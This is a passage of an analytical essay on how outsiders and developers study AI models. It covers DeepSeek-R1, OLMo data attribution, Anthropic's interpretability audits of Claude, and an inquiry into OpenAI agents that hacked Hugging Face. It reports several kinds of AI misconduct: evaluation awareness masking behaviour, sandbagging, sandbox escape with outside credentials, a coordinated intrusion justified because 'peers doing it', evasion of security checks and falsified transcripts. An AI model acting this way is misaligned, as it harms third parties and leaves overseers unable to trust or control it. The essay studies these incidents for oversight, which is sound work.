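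CrowdStrike could not explain the insecure code and says it lacks the information to do so. It suggests that DeepSeek may have trained R1 to comply with a Chinese rule that AI services must "adhere to core socialist values". R1 may then have learned to associate these groups with bad things in general, so that it behaves badly when their names come up. Researchers call this sort of spillover from narrow training into unrelated tasks emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately taught R1 to write insecure code.

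Other explanations fit some of the evidence just as well. According to *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, a Tom's Hardware article on an earlier account of the tests, code for a system run by the Islamic State had nearly twice as many flaws. Developers everywhere train their models to be wary of the Islamic State, so loyalty to the Communist Party isn't needed to explain that result. DeepSeek had not responded to the findings.

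### A replication that failed

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz describes an independent attempt to reproduce the effect, made with Aditya Singh in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They ran two of CrowdStrike's main triggers and a control five times on each of 20 tasks and saw no noticeable difference. Simpler yes-or-no grading, such as asking whether the code was open to one particular attack, did not change the result.

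That is weaker evidence against CrowdStrike than it looks. With only 100 answers per prompt, a standard significance test would miss a difference of 8 percentage points about seven times in ten. The AI judge also rated 85 per cent of the code as vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for a trigger to raise that share. (A commenter who read the answers thought the judge was right.) A further test, which deserves more weight, used 282 samples from an existing security benchmark that checks code with fixed rules instead of an AI judge. It also found no noticeable difference.

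The two teams' vulnerability rates for R1's ordinary code, 19 and 85 per cent, are much further apart than CrowdStrike's own rates for the Tibet prompt and the plain prompt. The teams presumably used different tasks and different standards of vulnerability, but nobody can check because CrowdStrike did not publish its full list of tasks or its instructions to the judge. gersonkroiz names these missing details as one possible reason for the failure, along with the team's lack of a security background. The first obstacle to an explanation is therefore a security vendor's secrecy about its tests, even though R1's developer had published the model's weights.

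It is therefore still unknown whether the trigger words matter at all. Outsiders could test this on published tasks, where around 400 answers per prompt would detect a difference of the size CrowdStrike reported four times in five. They could also look for the stage of training at which any effect began, since DeepSeek has published V3-Base, the model it trained further to make R1. There is some reason to suspect that later training, known as post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026), a study of open models that include several from Chinese companies, traces their geopolitical bias to post-training. But its models were choosing sides in scenarios such as an airspace dispute between China and the United States, and a model could take China's side there without writing worse code for Tibetans.

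DeepSeek has not disclosed whether it trained R1 to be biased against these groups, and the weights contain no record of it. CrowdStrike notes that Chinese law requires AI providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. Even without downloading R1, a Chinese regulator may therefore be better able to explain it than anyone who has only the weights.

### A fault traced to its training data

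With a fully open model, researchers have got much further. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, an earlier Ai2 model, and found that it sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction about format. For example, it refused to suggest something cruel to yell at one's parents, but sometimes complied when the user asked for the same thing in no more than 50 words. Nobody had planted this behaviour, unlike those in the auditing games.

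The fault appeared during a stage of training called direct preference optimisation. Ai2 had collected 378,341 prompts, each with an accepted and a rejected response, and trained the model to favour the accepted one. Xiao and Aranguri wanted to know which of these pairs were responsible. For each pair they ran both responses through the model as it stood before this stage, averaged the activations over each response, and subtracted:

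*v*(pair) = mean activation(accepted) − mean activation(rejected)

The result is a list of numbers that can be treated as a direction, roughly the one in which the pair pushes the model. They computed a similar direction for the fault by subtracting the activations for a refusal from those for a harmful answer and averaging the difference over 150 prompts. They then ranked every pair by the cosine of the angle between its direction and the fault's. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated.

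To test whether the fault's direction affected behaviour, the researchers added it to the earlier model's activations at layer 20. That model had never complied with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, but with the direction added it complied with 29 per cent of them. The addition hardly affected its responses to requests without the instruction. The direction can therefore produce the behaviour, but the finished model may produce it through a different mechanism, and its own compliance rate is much lower, at 7.63 per cent.

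For a stronger test, the researchers changed the data and repeated the training. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8 per cent of the total, cut the rate of harmful answers from 7.63 to 2.86 per cent, while removing 30,000 at random cut it only to 6.67. Many of the top pairs were mislabelled, with the harmful answer accepted and the refusal rejected. Swapping the labels of the top 30,000 brought the rate down to 1.66 per cent, although the model's score on a mathematics test also fell, from 72.5 to 68.2. When the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs, asking another AI model which accepted answers were toxic worked better than using the ranking.

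Anyone with the weights from before and after the preference stage could have found the direction and added it to the activations. Tracing the fault to particular pairs required the data, and confirming the cause also required the training code and the earlier checkpoint. Xiao and Aranguri chose OLMo because they knew of no other recent, competitive family of models with all of these available. For the same reason, they could study only one family and tested only one fault in depth. With R1, outsiders could at most find a direction and add it to the activations.

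Even here, part of the explanation depends on information other companies keep secret. Twenty language models wrote the responses, and OpenAI's GPT-4o graded them to decide which to accept. InternLM, Google's Gemma and GPT-4o itself stood out for how many of their accepted responses were near the top of the ranking. GPT-4o often preferred a harmful answer to a refusal, and because it is a closed model, Ai2 could not explain why by publishing more.

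The study also does not explain how the network combines a harmful request with a word limit to produce compliance. We know which examples caused the behavior, as OpenAI knew which update had made GPT-4o flatter people. The advantage here is that outsiders established the cause and other outsiders can check it.

### What tracing can establish about OLMo 3

Ettinger and colleagues write that their release lets people trace OLMo 3's chains of thought back to the original training data. Ai2's tool for this is OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built for the previous generation of OLMo models. The largest model it covered then was trained on 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

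OLMoTrace looks for stretches of the model's answer that appear word for word in the training data. Scanning trillions of tokens each time would take far too long, so Ai2 sorted every position in the data in advance by the text that follows it, which makes finding a phrase like looking up a word in a dictionary. The tool then ranks the matches by how unlikely they are to occur by chance, estimated by multiplying together the frequency of each token:

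*P*(span) = *p*(*t*₁) × *p*(*t*₂) × … × *p*(*t*ₖ)

Long stretches of rare words get the lowest values, and the tool keeps those with the lowest values, one for every 20 tokens in the answer. For each stretch, it shows up to ten documents, the most relevant first. The tool takes 4.5 seconds to process an answer of typical length, around 450 tokens.

A match proves that the text was in the training data, which is often useful. If the model generates the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can open the web page with those words and judge whether to believe it. An auditor could check whether the training data included a test question. Other matches are less informative. Liu and colleagues show the model solving a competition problem with a calculation that also appears in its training data, but the calculation is the number of ways to choose four things from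 ten, which any combinatorics textbook might contain.

A match between a model's answer and a training document does not show that the document caused the answer. The model might have written the same words without that document, and a document with no words in common might have influenced the answer more. Methods exist for estimating each training example's influence, but they require too much computation to use on trillions of tokens.

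Finding no match proves little, because a small change of wording can hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that when variables in a piece of code are renamed, OLMoTrace finds only short fragments shared by many documents and no longer ranks the true source first. Exact matching is even less useful for explaining judgements. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), researchers traced an OLMo 2 model's answers to moral dilemmas and found little copied text. About 86 per cent of the copied text was in the model's reasoning and only 1 per cent in its decision. The 1 per cent may only reflect how short the decisions are, but either way an overseer learns nothing about the decision from the tool.

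Retraining without the suspect data is a better test of cause, and anyone is allowed to do this with OLMo 3. But training the larger OLMo 3 model, which has 32 billion weights, took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 specialised chips, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. Post-training took nine of those days. A university might afford to repeat one late stage, as Xiao and Aranguri did with a smaller model, but it could hardly afford to repeat the whole run every time someone suspected the web pages used in the first stage.

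To investigate whether OLMo 3 would deceive its operators, an overseer could search the post-training data for examples that reward false reports of success, then retrain the model without them. If the model still misreported its work, the overseer would have ruled out one cause but would still have billions of documents to examine. If the misreporting stopped, the overseer would still not know what the model would do in a situation unlike any in the data or the tests.

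### How far open models lag, and what transfers

Findings about open models are useful to an overseer of GPT-6 Astra or Claude only if the models are alike in the relevant way. The capability gap is fairly small. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. The method is generous to open models, because it counts one as having caught up once the closed model's lead is no longer statistically significant. If the open model has to score higher than the closed one, the estimate rises to six months.

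Both figures may still be too low. Epoch AI points out that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* compares results on the two kinds of test and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months on cyber capabilities, which matter a good deal for risk.

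Fully open models lag further behind the frontier. Ettinger and colleagues claim only that their best OLMo 3 model comes close to open-weight models of similar size, and the largest open-weight models are far bigger. The investor Tunguz gives the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3 as 2.8 trillion weights, nearly 90 times OLMo 3's 32 billion. Outsiders can therefore learn the most about fully open models, but these are the least like the frontier models they most need to understand.

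An open model that matches an older closed one in capability can also behave differently, because its developer used different data and rewarded different behaviour. Faults like OLMo 2's come from such details, so there is no reason to expect Claude to have the same 7.63 per cent problem with word limits. Even among four open models, the lie-detection results varied widely. Closed developers can still learn from the OLMo 2 case that AI-graded data can accidentally cause such a fault, and how to find it. A closed developer that grades its data in a similar way could use that method immediately, but outsiders could only ask whether it had. Behaviour that appears only in more capable models will not show up in open ones until they reach that level, and by then the closed models will have advanced further.

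### Too little study, or opacity?

One could object that open models remain unexplained mainly because hardly anyone has studied them. The large ones are expensive to run and even more expensive to study. At one byte per weight, R1 takes up 671 gigabytes of memory, more than eight of the chips that trained OLMo 3 can hold together, and Kimi K3 would need about four times as much. Most researchers work on models small enough for their budgets, and new models come out faster than anyone can examine the old ones.

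A good many of the missing facts could be found with existing methods. Settling the dispute over R1's code would take a larger sample and an agreed marking scheme, not a scientific advance. The OLMo 2 fault was in a public model, and ranking all 378,341 pairs to find its source took 36 hours on a gaming graphics card and cost about $10. A few weeks' work would probably uncover other such faults, and blaming mechanistic opacity for the failure to find them would excuse overseers too easily.

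Researchers have studied some open models intensively and with full access, but in *AuditBench* and in the work of Karvonen and colleagues, interpretability tools added little even when the weights were available. Closed developers, who have far more computing power than any outside group, do not fully understand their models either. More work with present methods would probably produce many more findings like Xiao and Aranguri's, which link a behaviour to the data behind it. Such work has so far produced few explanations of how a network generates a behaviour, though some of the additional effort would go into better methods, which could change this.

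Publishing a model's weights does not ensure that anyone analyzes them. It also cannot be undone, and it gives attackers the same access as auditors. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each. In the R1 dispute, a regulator would learn more by paying a competent team to run the test properly than by asking the next developer to publish its weights. To learn why R1 behaves as it does, the regulator would also need DeepSeek's training records, which it could inspect without making them public.

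## Interpretability inside Anthropic: examining a model before release

Outsiders can study the weights of R1 and OLMo, but Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, so its own researchers can look inside the networks while most other people can only send them queries. Anthropic reports some of what its researchers find in its system cards, which describe a developer's tests of a model at release. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes what the company believed was the first white-box audit of a frontier model before release.

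Much of the audit concerned whether Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested. In about 13 per cent of the conversations in which another AI model put it through invented scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that someone seemed to be testing it. Models seldom go on to do harm after writing this, so tests may make them look safer than they are. Leaving those conversations out would solve the problem only if models always wrote that they suspected a test when they did. The researchers therefore wanted to know whether unspoken recognition also affected Sonnet 4.5, and how the model would behave without that recognition.

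### Suppressing the recognition of a test

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and used it to compare an early snapshot from post-training with the finished model. On prompts that tempt a model to misbehave, features for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activity grew most. In one set of tests, the researchers measured feature activity only on the prompts, before the model had written anything, so these features could not simply have reflected the model's own remarks about a test. On ordinary documents, feature activity hardly changed.

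Another comparison used the scores that a language model gives to every possible next token. If *s*ₙ is the score from the new model and *s*ₑ the score from an earlier one, then

*s* = *s*ₙ + *α*(*s*ₙ − *s*ₑ)

exaggerates whatever has changed between them. At *α* = 0 this is just the new model, and at *α* = 1 the difference counts double. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the earlier model, the exaggerated Sonnet 4.5 pointed out tests more often and sooner. In one scenario it did so where the real Sonnet 4.5 had not, which suggests that the real model had also been close to doing so.

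To find out whether recognition affected behaviour, the researchers picked 14 directions in the activations that might represent recognition. Ten were features, and the other four came from pairs of sentences, using much the same subtraction that Xiao and Aranguri used on OLMo 2. For one of these four, the researchers subtracted the activations for a sentence about an AI talking to a user from those for a sentence about an AI undergoing testing. They then suppressed one direction at a time while the model worked, replacing the activations *h* with *h* − *cv*, where *v* is the direction and *c* sets the strength.

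In one scenario, the model worked for a company that had improperly shared trade techniques with students, and the model could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a trace. The unaltered model refused. With the "testing" direction suppressed, the model did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. The unaltered model had not mentioned a test in this case, so it may have refused partly because it recognized the test without saying so.

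| Invented scenarios | How often the unaltered model wrote of a test | Misaligned actions, unaltered | Highest rate after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots, which offer a chance to misbehave (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | A few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

As a control, the researchers suppressed ten randomly chosen features by the same amount on the honeypots. The model took no misaligned actions, so the misbehaviour was not simply a result of disturbing the network. This control is a fair match for the ten features being tested but less so for the four sentence-pair directions, which the researchers did not scale to a standard size. They also adjusted *c* by trial and error to get a large effect, and 8–9 per cent is the highest of 14 results, most of which were 5 per cent or less.

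Anthropic acknowledges that a direction might also represent something besides test recognition, such as ethical caution, or that suppressing it might impair the model's reasoning. The altered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual when an unaltered model misbehaves. Anthropic's researchers also examined 1,000 responses from an unaltered earlier snapshot. Where the model had not mentioned a test, the activity of four of the features only weakly predicted misbehaviour. Test recognition probably explains some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour, but little of the variation between responses.

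Some of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over Sonnet 4 is real. Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11 per cent of the honeypots and over 40 per cent of the sabotage prompts, and Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often on both, even with its test recognition suppressed.

In longer conversations, suppression mostly made the model more willing to follow harmful instructions. In one conversation, it managed a mine in the Democratic Republic of Congo and treated the poisoning of villagers downstream as acceptable. The researchers saw no sign that the model was trying to fool them, and none of the features that had grown during training related to deception or secrecy. They describe these experiments as "far from airtight", and an overseer should not take them as evidence that the model would never deceive its operators.

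### Reading activations in words

Someone still has to interpret a sparse autoencoder's features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that produces sentences instead. One copy of the language model writes a description of an activation *h*, and another copy produces an estimate *ĥ* from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making *ĥ* close to *h*, for example by keeping ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² small.

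A false description that led the second copy to the right numbers would earn the same reward as an accurate one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the training does not directly reward faithful explanations, so they checked their main findings with other methods.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic examined it with a tool that describes a model's activations in words. In one test, the model learned that an engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It declined to blackmail him and did not mention a test, but the tool's descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that in ten of 16 evaluations, the tool detected more than 5 per cent of the time that the model recognised a test, while the rate at which the model wrote that it was being tested stayed near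 zero in most of them.

The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports a 26 per cent rate of suspicion on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and a rate under 1 per cent in real conversations. This large difference matters because a tool that found suspicion everywhere would be useless. However, public benchmark problems may be easy to recognise for a model trained on similar ones.

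Anthropic also used the tool when Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and reported that the model's activations appeared to concern how to avoid detection. The tool helped researchers find the training data that made an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answer English questions in other languages. As with OLMo 2, that investigation required access to the data.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) presented another method, the Jacobian lens, which finds patterns in the middle layers that correspond to words the model could report but need not write. The researchers call this set of patterns the J-space. They swapped patterns to test whether they affect the model's answers. According to The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable*, replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant"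 changed the model's answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6.

The researchers also examined Sonnet 4.5 again. As the model read the emails in a blackmail scenario, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space before it had written anything. When the researchers disabled these patterns, the model attempted blackmail in some runs. The 2025 audit had found much the same result with a different method, so that finding is less likely to have been an accident of how the researchers chose their directions.

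The lens does not cover the whole network. Anthropic notes that the J-space is not involved in most of what a language model does, including recalling simple facts and writing grammatical sentences. Without it, the model could still chat normally but could no longer reason through several steps. A deception that required planning would therefore probably involve the J-space, but a trained habit of giving one false answer might not, and an auditor who saw nothing suspicious there could easily miss it.

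### What the findings changed

No interpretability result in these cards is known to have stopped a release. Anthropic chose the safeguards for Sonnet 4.5 based on tests of dangerous capabilities, and took the white-box results mainly as a reason to make its tests more realistic. It released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 without resolving a problem described in allthings.how's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, which reports that suppressing the model's ability to recognize tests increased deception more than it had in earlier models.

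Among later models, Claude Sonnet 5 had internal representations that largely distinguished tests from real use, though Anthropic had seen only modest effects on its behaviour. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic reported, based on its interpretability analyses, that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. An observer could not learn this from the actions alone, and it matters because a model that does not represent an action as wrong may need different training from one that does. The finding depends, however, on researchers having interpreted the relevant features correctly.

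Even so, Anthropic rated the alignment risk from Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards, as very low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated this rating on 24 July and found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. By 1 September the company had raised its rating from very low to low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the company disclosed incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic therefore changed the rating because of records of what models had done, although its interpretability team had reported something relevant in June.

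Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at low on 22 September and referred readers to the company's August risk report for the reasons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four arguments that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment in all settings, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the particular training the models received, and the alignment assessment. Interpretability is only part of the alignment assessment, so a white-box finding would have to be very serious to change the conclusion by itself. One limitation the report lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

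That limitation was more evident in the next release. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in which Anthropic put a model inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that it was not supposed to leave. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models. That suspicion could explain part of the drop, and Anthropic accepts that it makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. Researchers could check by suppressing test recognition and rerunning the sandbox scenarios, as was done with the honeypots in 2025.

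### Who could check the findings

Outsiders can check the methods better than the results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code, along with finished tools for several open models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the Jacobian lens on an open model. If other groups find that these tools give misleading results on open models, they will have good reason to doubt Anthropic's readings of Claude, though success on open models would not show that those readings are correct.

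Two outside organisations tested a version of Sonnet 4.5 before its release, and Anthropic published their summaries. The UK AI Security Institute found that the model mentioned being in an evaluation 16.6 per cent of the time, against 3.5 per cent for Sonnet 4. When the institute asked the model directly to tell tests from real use, it did no better than earlier models. This supports Anthropic's explanation that training had made the model's recognition of tests more prominent but not much more accurate. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, found unambiguous references to testing in 58 per cent of cases, against 22 per cent for Opus 4.1.

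Apollo also reported evidence that the model deliberately did badly when it had clues that a high score would lead developers to remove an ability. An overseer asking about deception would want to know this. Apollo learned it from the model's behaviour, whereas Anthropic's white-box comparison had found no features for deception. Apollo observed no strategic deception in its other tests, but could not rule out that this was partly because the model recognised it was being tested. Suppressing that recognition might have settled the matter, but the published summaries describe only what the model wrote and did, and neither organisation reports examining its activations.

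In 2026 METR, Frontier Design and the institute tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release. METR's work on Mythos 5.1 concerned that model's ability to do AI research, not whether Anthropic had interpreted its activations correctly.

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the work of Gurnee and colleagues, and introduces them in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Two of them, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), describe putting several rounds of questions to Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in May and June in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* The paper was still changing, partly in response to them, and they marked the passages of their commentary that discuss findings made after their first draft. Reviewers can improve a paper this way without access to the model's weights, but they still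 have to trust the company to run the experiments properly and report the ones that fail.

Outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for the rest, including every measurement of Claude's activations, the choice of directions to suppress, and whether the company left out any results. Its risk report is also redacted. Anything Anthropic has learned about Claude but not published is now hidden from outsiders by the company's secrecy rather than the model's opacity.

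An auditor with white-box access could check the main 2025 result fairly easily. It would run the 100 honeypots with each of the 14 directions suppressed, with each of the ten random features suppressed, and with the model unaltered, for a total of 2,500 runs. The auditor could also add its own directions and scenarios, which would be a better test than repeating Anthropic's.

### Can interpretability give assurance?

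Amodei's case for interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* is strongest where a model's behaviour is unreliable evidence. If a model can hide its aims from testers, examining its computation directly gives them information that does not depend on what the model writes.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, disagreed in May 2025 in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Existing tools explain only part of what a network does, so deception could go undetected in the rest. Researchers may find signs of deception, but finding none does not show that the model is honest. Nanda still argued for using interpretability alongside tests of behaviour and other safeguards, because none of these methods is reliable enough alone.

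Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott went further that month in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that a neural network, like the weather or a brain, may be too complex to reduce to a mechanism a person can follow. Years of attempts, they said, had produced little of practical use. They preferred to work from the top down, finding how a network represents a whole concept and then changing that representation, without tracing how the network's parts interact.

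The Sonnet 4.5 audit is a small test of Hendrycks and Hiscott's view. The sentence-pair directions are an example of the top-down approach, while the sparse autoencoder comes from the effort to break a network into its components. In the longer conversations, at least one direction from each approach increased several kinds of concerning behaviour when suppressed. Hendrycks and Hiscott were right that researchers could get useful results without a full mechanistic explanation, but they were too dismissive of the tools that came out of the search for one.

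Some evidence also supports Amodei. Written answers alone would not have revealed most of the test recognition in Opus 4.6, and evidence from three different methods now suggests that this recognition influences Claude's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI auditors using their tool could sometimes uncover a planted fault without seeing the training data. In the auditing game, every human team that had the model's weights could also see the training data. However, Karvonen and colleagues found that tools which describe activations in words did not help predict how ordinary models would behave.

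These findings do not refute Nanda's argument. Researchers using the 2026 tools detected test recognition because they looked for it and could compare the readings with behaviour. Nobody has a comparable check for a kind of deception they have never seen, as he and his co-authors explained in their paper on deception detectors. Amodei's 2027 target for tools that reliably detect most problems has not yet passed, but Anthropic's own risk report does not rely on such a tool.

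Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, after simple probes did better at spotting harmful requests. In December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* set out a broader change of direction. The team would start from a practical safety problem, try simple methods first, and judge its work by measurable progress on the problem instead of by how much of the network it could explain. The best objection is that a focus on easily measured progress may draw effort away from the deeper understanding that a future, more deceptive model would require.

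Anthropic has since made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that his team used to concentrate on a long-term attempt to understand networks fully, but over the past year has shifted towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months, such as monitoring activations and investigating why a model misbehaved. Since a full explanation is no longer the main near-term aim of either of the field's two best-known teams, overseers should not base policy on having one soon.

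Lindsey's reasons also show why giving up on interpretability would be a mistake. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Overseers who rely on a model's text will therefore miss more, and the activations that might reveal what the text omits are on the developers' computers.

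## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: what outside investigators could establish

Anthropic's outside reviewers commented on its interpretability work without access to Claude's weights. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, OpenAI gave three outside researchers a good deal of confidential material in the summer of 2026, including the models' raw chains of thought.

The company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. That July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software, on tens of thousands of agents. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a command line. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and had meant to isolate the agents from the internet. The agents got out, and between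 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and made this public the next day.

### The terms of the inquiry

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they found and the terms on which OpenAI let them investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another research organisation. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They took no fee, but to analyse the records they had free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000.

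The inquiry rested on an agreement, not on any legal power, and the two sides settled on seven questions:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did they have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did their reasoning develop?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the test itself encourage the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. Everything else was out of scope, including how training had produced the behaviour, whether similar incidents had happened before, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The investigators also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident.

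OpenAI also chose the period, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives as 7 to 13 July. The period officially began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts Wijk and colleagues reviewed date from 7 July or later.

The investigators were free to publish the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other information that was not already public. In return, the report opens with a statement of whether OpenAI removed anything important that the two sides could not agree how to describe. According to that statement, the only important redactions are those noted in the report.

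The investigators could not query the research model that powered about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, so they lacked even black-box access to it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. The investigators could use Sol, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each dataset. They had mainly outside-the-box access, through logs and conversations with staff.

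### What the records revealed

By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. They also had over 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had improvised inside a service meant for installing software. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had used this board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

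The transcripts changed the public account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for the answers to their test. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out a general way to get the answers. Many of the agents' chains of thought described a worry that an automated grader would read the transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the permitted method. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about this grader, but OpenAI had not set one up.

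An AI model labelled the motives that appeared in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the grader in 97 transcripts, an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89, and a wish to help other agents in 21. Grading was the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. OpenAI's own report, published the same day, also mentions that the agents hoped to find solutions on Hugging Face, but it leaves out their interest in the grader, which was the more common main motive.

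The test, ExploitGym, also contributed to the incident. Its developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its programs cannot be exploited in the way the task demands. An agent given one of these programs had no legitimate way to succeed, and some agents had budgets large enough to keep trying for days.

The agents often acknowledged that they were doing something they should not. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided not to take part. Only between three and six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. Many tried to avoid automated security checks, but the investigators found very little reasoning about how to deceive people.

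The investigators produced a detailed account of a complicated event without a theory of how either model works. They relied on logs and chains of thought, which outsiders could read only because OpenAI provided them.

### How a fuller set of records changed the account

The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts when they arrived and, at their request, about 200 more during the visit. It had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that could easily miss the planning that came first. Late on the last day, the investigators received the complete contents of the message board, about 1.2 million entries, most of them file fragments. In their first draft, they told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions.

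On 3 August the investigators asked for broader data. OpenAI preferred to proceed with the existing datasets, because gathering more would take much longer, and invited them back to clarify how it had compiled those datasets. During the second visit, the investigators tested how much was missing by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and trying to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could match only three of those to agents in the transcripts. OpenAI searched further and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

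OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts for a third visit, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. Some of these were already in the first set. The investigators repeated their test on 100 new messages. They found the exact action that had written 93 of them and the probable author of six more. From this they concluded that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. If the true share had been only 95 per cent, the chance of finding at least 99 authors out of 100 would have been

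0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 0.04

so a figure above 95 per cent is reasonable, although a sample of 100 is too small to show that it is far above. Many transcripts also lacked short stretches of activity, and the investigators put the share of activity they could actually read at a bit over 90 per cent.

With the fuller set, they could match almost any message to the agent that wrote it and see what that agent had been doing at the time. They had still been very unsure after the second visit how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was, but after the third they could describe who had assigned work to whom and in what order the main projects had developed. They also discovered that a word they had taken for the name of a project phase was the name of an agent, which had given hundreds of assignments to others.

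On the third visit, the investigators also learned that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. Without the extra data, they would have published an account based on those transcripts without knowing that some entries were false.

The sampling test is worth copying because outsiders can use it to check whether a developer has supplied complete records. It requires two sets of records that the developer did not assemble together, in this case the messages and the transcripts. The investigators had also written in their second draft that most of the relevant activity was missing. The prospect of publication gave OpenAI a good reason to supply the rest, and may have influenced its decision to do so.

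### What OpenAI kept back

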